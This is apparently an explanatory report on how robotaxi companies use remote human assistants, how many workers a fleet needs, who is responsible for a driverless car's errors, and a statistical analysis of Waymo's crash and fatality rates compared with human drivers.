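In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers and brakes the car directly. Unlike advice, this depends on a fast connection. At 30 mph a car covers about 13 metres a second, so a picture that takes a quarter of a second to arrive shows the car more than three metres behind its true position. The driver's command then takes time to travel back. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

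The table combines the companies' letters with figures they later gave to Markey's office. The delays are for a signal travelling one way.

| Company | Where the remote workers are | Can they drive the vehicle? | Delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | No | 100–140; at worst 500 |
| Motional | Las Vegas | No | 300 to the worker, 80 back |
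| Nuro | United States | No | 200 |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | No, apart from a 2 mph tool it has used only in training | 150 from the U.S., 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | No | At worst 333 |

Tesla's letter describes the clearest case of remote driving. The company's workers can first nudge a car forwards or backwards, change its destination or restart its computers. If everything else has failed, they can take over the steering and pedals of a stationary car and move it out of a bad position, so the company doesn't have to wait for someone to reach it. The delay in the remote connection matters much less at the low speeds involved.

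Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built something close to it. If a car has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road, a worker on the Event Response Team could move it by prompting it to creep forward at 2 mph with the wheels at a fixed angle. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon, criticises the company's wording more generally in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*. He points out that in calling the car "in charge" of the driving, Waymo has not denied that a person does some of it. His reading is fair, because a worker who draws a path round an obstacle does part of a driver's job, even though the software steers and can reject the path.

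Markey's office emphasizes that Waymo's connection to the Philippines is slower. The extra tenth of a second matters little to someone who takes several seconds to study a scene and answer, though it would matter a great deal to someone steering. The office's complaint about licences is stronger. Waymo's overseas workers, about half the total, hold Philippine driving licences. The company trains them in local road rules, but they have not had to pass an American driving test, even though they may have to judge whether an American school bus is loading.

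DARPA's 2007 rules would have prohibited all of this, even a car requesting a person's help to identify which lane the cones had closed.

### How many workers a fleet needs

Suppose a car asks for help once every *H* hours and each request occupies a worker for *m* minutes. The share of one worker's time that the car uses is

w = m / (60H)

A car that needs one minute every half hour uses 1/30 of a worker, so on average one worker could serve 30 cars.

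Cruise is the only large operator to have published figures on both its cars' requests for help and the staff who answer them. It did so in November 2023, after The New York Times reported that workers stepped in every 2.5 to five miles. According to the company's figures in CNBC's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023), assistance sessions took up 2 to 4 percent of driving time, workers answered more than 98 percent of them within three seconds, and there was one worker for every 15 to 20 cars. Many sessions needed no help in the end, because the software opened them before it had confirmed a problem.

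If each car needed help 2 to 4 percent of the time, one worker who was never idle could have served 25 to 50 cars. Cruise's workers were therefore busy between 30 and 80 percent of the time. The company needed that idle time, since a worker who is always busy cannot pick up a new request within three seconds.

The Times also reported 1.5 workers per vehicle, in a passage quoted on Nexa (2023), an Italian mailing list. The figure of one worker per 15 to 20 cars is lower because it counts only the remote assistants on duty at one time. Each worked 40 hours a week in a control room that never closed, so Cruise needed at least four employees to fill one seat. It therefore employed 0.2 to 0.3 remote assistants per car. The rest of the 1.5 must have been other staff, and Mathews lists customer service, crisis management and roadside dispatch at the same site. The remote assistants also monitored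 Cruise's human drivers, and alerted a supervisor if a driver blinked too slowly or let go of the wheel.

No company has been as open since. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles need remote help, and several called the figure a trade secret. Tesla named its two centres but not the number of people in them. Waymo disclosed more in *Advice, not control* (2026), which reports about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. Those cars drive more than four million miles and give more than 400,000 rides a week. Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* treats the ratio of workers to cars as an important clue to how often the cars need help.

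The remote staff cannot secretly be driving the cars, because there are too few of them. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. Divided among 400,000 rides, that is at most about one minute and 45 seconds of a worker's time per ride. A taxi driver is needed for the whole ride and for the drive to the next passenger.

Much of the difference between Waymo's 43 cars per worker and Cruise's 15 to 20 may come from how the cars are counted. Waymo's 3,000 cars include those that are charging or parked. Together they drive four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If they average 15 to 20 mph while driving, some 1,200 to 1,600 are moving at any moment, or 17 to 23 per worker, which is close to Cruise's figure. Waymo's workers may still be idle more of the time. McNamara wrote that requests per mile have fallen substantially, but nobody outside the company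 can check this without the request rate.

### When every car asks at once

The formula gives the average number of workers needed, which is a safe guide to staffing only if the cars need help at different times. If 300 cars each need one minute of help every half hour, the average is 10 workers. With 15 workers, most requests get a quick answer on a normal day. But if a power cut puts out the traffic lights and every car needs a minute of help at once, the workers have 300 minutes of work between them, and the last car waits 20 minutes.

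If the cars request help again at each junction where the traffic lights are out, the queue of requests never clears. A car that reaches such a junction every two minutes and needs a minute's help each time takes up half of one worker's time. According to Guillaud's *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (2026), Waymo has about a thousand cars in San Francisco. At that rate, the city alone would need 500 workers, seven times as many as the company had on duty worldwide in February. These numbers are only an illustration, but they are consistent with the long waits during the power cut of December 2025. Stuck cars also block other cars, which creates new requests.

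Hiring enough people for the busiest hour of the year would leave nearly all of them idle the rest of the time. Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its workers are and, when the load rises, takes cars out of service, calls in more staff or moves requests to another centre. This should work when demand builds over an hour or so, but it comes too late for a power cut, when the cars are already on the road with passengers in them. The lasting remedy is software that can get through a junction without human help when the traffic lights are out.

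Remote workers cannot fix some failures. Guillaud reports that on 4 July 2026, fireworks and traffic jams in San Francisco held up driverless cars for so long that many ran out of battery, which made the jams worse. Someone had to go out to those cars. The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, who had welcomed the technology, then urged Congress to regulate it.

### Whether a car that asks for help is driverless

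Critics take the remote staff as proof that the cars are less autonomous than their makers claim. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* describes largely invisible workforces behind machines that supposedly run by themselves. Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, reports research that driverless taxi services redistribute work across other roles. Guillaud adds the depot workers who clean and update the cars and fetch them when they fail. All of this fits Mindell's argument that automation moves people instead of removing them. Waymo hardly disputes that argument, and in its letter to Markey it boasts of the mechanics, electricians and security staff its service employs.

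The newsletter Changing Lanes replies that human drivers get the same kind of help. When a taxi driver radios a dispatcher about a confusing situation, nobody thinks the dispatcher is driving. Aurora used the same comparison in its letter. McNamara, a former Navy jet pilot, rejected a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because they follow a flight from start to finish, while Waymo's workers only answer questions.

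Both sides are partly right because they are judging different claims. The business is plainly not "human-free". For safety, though, what matters is whether the car depends on a person when something goes wrong. A safety driver has to notice the danger unprompted and act within a second or two, which people do badly. A remote worker gets a specific question about a car that is supposed to be safe already, and can take several seconds to answer. A slow answer usually causes only a delay. A Waymo car is driverless by that test, and the 2007 robots mostly were too, although their chase drivers had the harder job of watching for trouble.

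The test has exceptions. The car that passed the school bus acted on a person's answer, so its safety depended on that answer. Waiting is not always safe, because a stopped car can block a fire engine. After a shooting in Austin in March 2026, Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) pointed to the limits of remote supervision when the public needs urgent intervention. A system built to respond to the car's requests for help is less useful when people in the street need the car to move.

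The remote workers can lose concentration. Missy Cummings told CNBC that she worried about how companies use them, and mentioned an air traffic controller who may have fallen asleep on the job. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility gives its workers a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Answering short questions is probably easier to do well than watching a road where nothing happens, but no company has published its workers' error rate.

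Driverless cars are unlikely to stop needing people soon. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as Waymo expanded to 15 American cities, its cars kept encountering situations they had no set response for.

### Who is responsible

When a driverless car runs a red light, it is harder to assign blame than with a human driver, because nobody aboard was driving and the remote worker who advised the software may be on another continent. Koopman argues that if remote workers count as drivers, regulators need to decide who licenses them, which country's law applies and who is accountable for their mistakes.

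California mainly regulates the company. The state's Public Utilities Commission has authorised Waymo to carry passengers, and rules from April 2026 let police cite a company for its car's traffic violations. The state also regulates remote staff to some extent. Zoox told Markey that it trains its workers to meet a Department of Motor Vehicles rule. Nuro, which develops self-driving software, told him that the department reviews its California-based remote assistants and adds them to its permits. These rules do not determine who pays damages after a crash.

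There are no federal standards for remote assistance. Senator Edward J. Markey's office has announced a bill that would set standards for remote workers' location and qualifications and for connection delay. It would also require companies to report on their remote operations, which could reveal how often the cars send requests for help.

Britain has gone further in writing responsibility into law. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each self-driving vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for the way it drives. The Act also provides for licensed operators to run journeys with nobody in charge on board, and makes them responsible for detecting and responding to problems. It then matters much less whether the person at the screen was driving or only giving advice, because the operator has to deal with the problem either way.

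## Are cars without drivers safer?

In 2015 David Mindell asked who had demonstrated a fully autonomous car that was safer, and nobody had. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no one in the driver's seat. Waymo calculates that they had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a reduction of almost the same size using a different method and fewer miles. This is good evidence that one company's driverless cars have fewer injury crashes on city streets. There have been too few deaths to conclude much about fatal crashes, and the operators of most other driverless fleets have not published enough data for outsiders to calculate a crash rate.

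### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo's data on its own crashes come from the reports that NHTSA has required companies operating automated vehicles to file since 2021. Many of these crashes are trivial. In 41 percent of the collisions between vehicles or with fixed objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Human crash data come from police reports, and people seldom call the police about a scratch. Comparing every Waymo contact with only the human crashes reported to police would make Waymo look much worse than it is.

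Waymo therefore compares only crashes that injured somebody, set off an airbag, or caused a serious injury or death. It counts a crash no matter who was at fault and whether the injured person was inside or outside its car.

For the human side, Waymo uses police reports and traffic counts from the counties where it operates, limited to passenger vehicles and to the kinds of road its cars use, leaving out freeways. It then adjusts for where in each county its cars drive, because busy districts have more crashes per mile. The adjusted benchmark is a weighted average:

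B = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Here *r* is the human crash rate in each small area and *w* is the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Suppose people have two injury crashes per million miles in the quiet half of a city and six in the busy half. If Waymo drives three-quarters of its miles in the busy half, the benchmark is five crashes per million miles, while people who split their driving evenly between the halves average four.

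The injury benchmark needs one more correction, because NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to police. Waymo therefore counts every 100 reported crashes by human drivers as about 147. The 32 percent figure is the least certain number in the calculation, because it is a national estimate and reporting habits differ from place to place. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries.

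Both rates are based on the number of crashed vehicles, not the number of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles driven. Waymo counts each of its cars that crashes, so the human rate has to be calculated the same way. Using the number of crashes instead would nearly halve the human rate, because police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average.

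### Where the reduction comes from

The table compares Waymo's injury crashes with the number its benchmark predicts for human drivers over the same distance. The ranges are 95 percent intervals that allow for chance in Waymo's counts but treat the human figures as exact, so the full uncertainty is somewhat larger.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
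| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–100% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% | 37–73% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
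| All injury crashes, including types not listed | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

Nearly half of the total reduction comes from intersections. The pedestrian figure also matters, because DARPA's course had no pedestrians and Waymo's mistakes around them have attracted so much attention. Waymo's cars had seven injury crashes with pedestrians in 271 million miles, compared with 93 expected, which is strong evidence that the cars usually avoid people on foot.

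Rear-end crashes show the smallest improvement, seemingly because people still run into the back of a Waymo about as often as they run into one another. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examines federal crash reports from all driverless operators. In the more severe rear-end crashes between 2021 and 2024, the driverless car hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit it from behind. If Waymo's 88 rear-end crashes divide in the same way, its cars were hit from behind about 78 times. Human drivers would be hit from behind in roughly half of their 169 crashes, or about 85. Nearly all of the improvement therefore seems to come from Waymo's cars rarely hitting the vehicle ahead.

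This is also relevant to the complaint that driverless cars cause rear-end crashes by braking oddly. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a couple of crashes that may have followed needless braking. But if such crashes were common, driverless cars should be struck noticeably more often than human-driven ones.

Waymo's rate of injury crashes varies little between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human benchmark varies much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is larger in San Francisco (90 percent) than in Phoenix (71 percent) mainly because the human benchmark is higher there. Even if the San Francisco benchmark were double the true human rate, the true reduction would still be about 80 percent.

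Earlier peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's researchers had similar results with much less data. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.14 million miles up to October 2023. By Jang's account, it found 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes, although the injury result was based on only a handful of crashes over that distance. A follow-up study covering 56.7 million miles found the largest reduction at intersections, as do the latest figures.

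### An independent count

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) accounted for under-reporting by filtering the companies' crash reports rather than scaling up the human figures. It kept only crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. An airbag deployment counted, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene did not. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, only 22 percent met that standard.

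Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The rate was 68 percent lower, but allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60 to 76 percent. For injury crashes, IIHS found a reduction of 81 percent, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

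The institute's results by city are less favorable. It found 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71 percent fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where it had little data. The San Francisco figure includes crashes that only damaged property, so it does not contradict Waymo's 90 percent figure for injuries. Together, the two figures suggest that the cars there are much better at avoiding serious crashes than minor ones, so the injury figure is a poor measure of crashes in general.

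IIHS has some connection to Waymo. Under a heading about research partners, Waymo's safety page quotes the institute's chief research officer praising the company for publishing its data. But the researchers chose the crashes and did the comparison themselves, and the insurers who fund the institute have little reason to underestimate crashes they may have to pay for.

### What the deaths can show

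In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to travel without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. The formula is the one Ford's engineers used for the robots of 2007, so with *r* deaths per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−rn). For 95 percent confidence, the distance must be long enough that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of covering it without a death:

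n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3.0 / r

With a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, this gives 275 million miles. Waymo's cars had driven almost that far by June 2026, but crashes involving them had killed at least two people.

The first death in a crash involving a driverless car was in San Francisco in January 2025. The car, an empty Waymo, was stopped at a red light (Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*). The second was in Tempe in September 2025. A Waymo was pulling into a parking lot when a motorcycle struck it from behind, and another car then hit the rider. A third person died in Dallas in August 2026, after the period that Waymo's figures cover. A car struck him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

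Each death raises the distance a fleet needs to cover before it can claim to be no worse than people.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the death rate for human drivers at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At a rate of 1.2, human drivers covering the 271 million miles Waymo has driven would be expected to have 3.3 deaths, with a 37 percent chance of two or fewer. Waymo's two deaths are therefore weak evidence that its death rate is lower and no evidence that it is higher. They are also compatible with a large improvement, since Waymo would have about a one-in-seven chance of two or more deaths even if its true rate were 80 percent below the human one. Taken alone, two deaths over that distance fit any true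 rate between about 0.1 and 2.7 per 100 million miles.

The national rate is only a rough benchmark for Waymo's streets. It includes fast rural roads, where crashes are more often fatal, so human drivers on Waymo's streets might cause fewer than 3.3 deaths. But it also counts each death once, while a fatal crash between two cars is counted for both, which would raise the number expected for a fleet. Waymo has published local benchmarks for fatal crashes but doesn't yet compare its own results with them, because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

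Nothing in the accounts of these three deaths suggests that the Waymo caused them. But the human rate also includes deaths in crashes that another driver caused, so anyone who excludes such deaths for Waymo has to exclude them for human drivers too, which lowers the expected number of deaths.

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so they give a better indication. Waymo's figures imply three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, where about 58 would be expected. After allowing for chance, that is a reduction of at least 85 percent. Two of the three crashes occurred in San Francisco and one in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe, so two of the three are probably the fatal crashes.

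Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a crash as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. There are so few cases that three missing ones would double the total. The reduction would then be about 90 percent, which is still large.

Waymo also points to a simulation in which it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about ordinary fatal crashes, which often begin with speeding or drinking. But Waymo ran the simulation itself, and the simulation could include only the kinds of crash that human drivers have.

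### Who writes the reports

Waymo chooses what to put on its safety page. In June 2025 it refocused the page on the most severe outcomes, according to its release notes (Waymo (2025)), and comparisons for minor crashes are now in downloadable files. This is reasonable because minor crashes are the hardest to compare, and anyone can use the files to check the calculations.

Outsiders have more trouble checking how a crash happened, because the operator writes the description. Jang had a language model classify crashes from these descriptions and compared the results with separate data on which parts of the vehicles had touched. The contact data showed the driverless car striking the other vehicle in 26 cases, but the model classified only seven of them that way, even though its instructions were to use the point of contact alone. Many descriptions also leave out important facts. In 46 percent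 of the crashes where the operator had named a police agency elsewhere in the report, nothing in the description indicated that the crash was worth reporting to the police.

This affects judgements of fault more than crash rates, since Waymo and IIHS both count crashes regardless of fault. Understanding AI read the descriptions of 78 crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. Another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind in 48 of them, and the blame seemed mixed or unclear in only four. The pattern agrees with the counts by crash type, but the number judged to be Waymo's fault depends partly on Waymo's own account.

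In two of those crashes, nothing hit the Waymo. In one, the car had stopped in a freeway lane, and an SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which fell onto the road below. Waymo's comparison would leave out this crash because it happened on a freeway, but it would also leave it out on a city street, because police data omit vehicles that weren't hit. The same rule applies to human drivers, so it is fair in principle. But Waymo's cars seem to err most often by stopping in the wrong place, which can cause a crash between other vehicles. The comparison therefore probably misses some of the harm they cause, although two such cases out of 78 suggest that the amount is small.

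### The roads and the drivers in the comparison

Quartz (2026) reports a common objection from analysts that the cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), a paper on how to measure deployed AI systems, notes that comparing crashes per mile is not valid if the places and conditions differ. Waymo's weighting by area addresses much of this problem by comparing the cars with people driving in the same parts of the same cities.

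Waymo can't adjust the comparison for time of day because the traffic data are annual averages, even though crash rates are higher late at night. Human drivers also stay on the road in storms that lead Waymo to suspend its service. Neither difference looks large enough to account for an 82 percent reduction. A more serious limit is that the figures apply only to places where Waymo has driven many miles. None of its main cities gets much snow, and the comparison excludes freeways, so it can't be used to argue against California's decision to bar the cars from them.

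The average human driver is also a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Waymo accepts that a sober, attentive driver would be a more demanding comparison, but says nobody can calculate such drivers' crash rate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. If they had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's rate would still be 64 percent lower than theirs. To match Waymo, they would need less than a fifth of the average driver's rate.

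The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims for human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the driverless cars had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90 percent fewer than people driving cars from 2018 to 2021, the newest in the comparison. Modern safety equipment therefore explains very little of the difference, although human-driven cars have improved since 2021.

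Driverless cars often travel empty, which makes their crashes look milder because there is nobody inside to injure. Jang found no passenger aboard in 52 percent of driverless crashes. Among the more severe crashes, 28 percent of those involving a driverless car injured someone, compared with 66 percent for human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the driverless share rose to 44 percent, so empty cars explained about two-fifths of the gap.

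Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes that set off airbags are also down by 82 percent. This is a good answer to the objection that the improvement comes from empty seats. But empty miles also matter because a car that drives a mile to fetch a passenger adds a mile of risk for everyone outside it. More than half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried passengers. If only half of its miles everywhere did, its injury crashes per passenger-carrying mile would be twice the published rate, but still 64 percent below the human rate. Comparing that doubled rate with the imaginary driver who is twice as safe as average leaves a reduction of 29 percent. Both assumptions are deliberately harsh, so the real advantage is probably much larger.

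The company understates its case when it argues that its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80 percent before it caused a net increase in crashes. At 18 percent of the human rate of injury crashes, its cars could drive about five and a half times the distance they replaced before injury crashes returned to their old level.

### Other driverless fleets

Cruise's driverless taxis crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's, according to Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024). The distances were short, about a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise, but both companies' cars were driving in heavy city traffic.

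*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a University of Michigan study, tested Autoware.Universe, a free, open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. Autoware passed only 6 of 14 tests of basic driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as an average human driver. Its makers have far less experience than Waymo of running a taxi fleet, but both systems are level 4.

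For most commercial fleets, nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that only Waymo published its driverless mileage. The institute counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, but could not tell whether those numbers were high or low.

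Tesla publishes even less about its crashes. According to Understanding AI, it reported two injury crashes involving its Austin taxis in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, but it blacks out the descriptions. For most of that time an employee was riding in the front passenger seat, so the record would be weak evidence about driverless operation even if the mileage were known. Over the same months Zoox reported five injury crashes and May Mobility reported two. In one of the May Mobility crashes, the safety driver fell asleep with his hand on the wheel, which stopped the car from steering, and it hit a fire hydrant. These counts include cars with safety drivers and are too small to rank the companies.

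China is the largest gap in the evidence. Apollo Go, the taxi service of the technology company Baidu, announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million miles without drivers, well over half of Waymo's total at the time. A record that long could show whether Waymo's results are typical. But the Chinese government publishes no crash data, and Shladover told Understanding AI that censors remove people's posts about the cars' failures. Outsiders mainly learn of events too big to hide. In April 2026, for example, an apparent shutdown left Apollo Go cars stopped across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and seems to have caused several crashes.

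Waymo's record shows that a car without a driver can be much safer than the average human driver on the streets it was designed for. It doesn't show that cars from a company with different sensors, software or standards for deciding when a car is ready would be as safe, or that Waymo's own cars will remain so as the fleet grows and the software changes. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, thinks the present system of crash reports "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion. Requiring every operator to report its driverless miles, a figure Waymo already publishes voluntarily, would be a cheap improvement.
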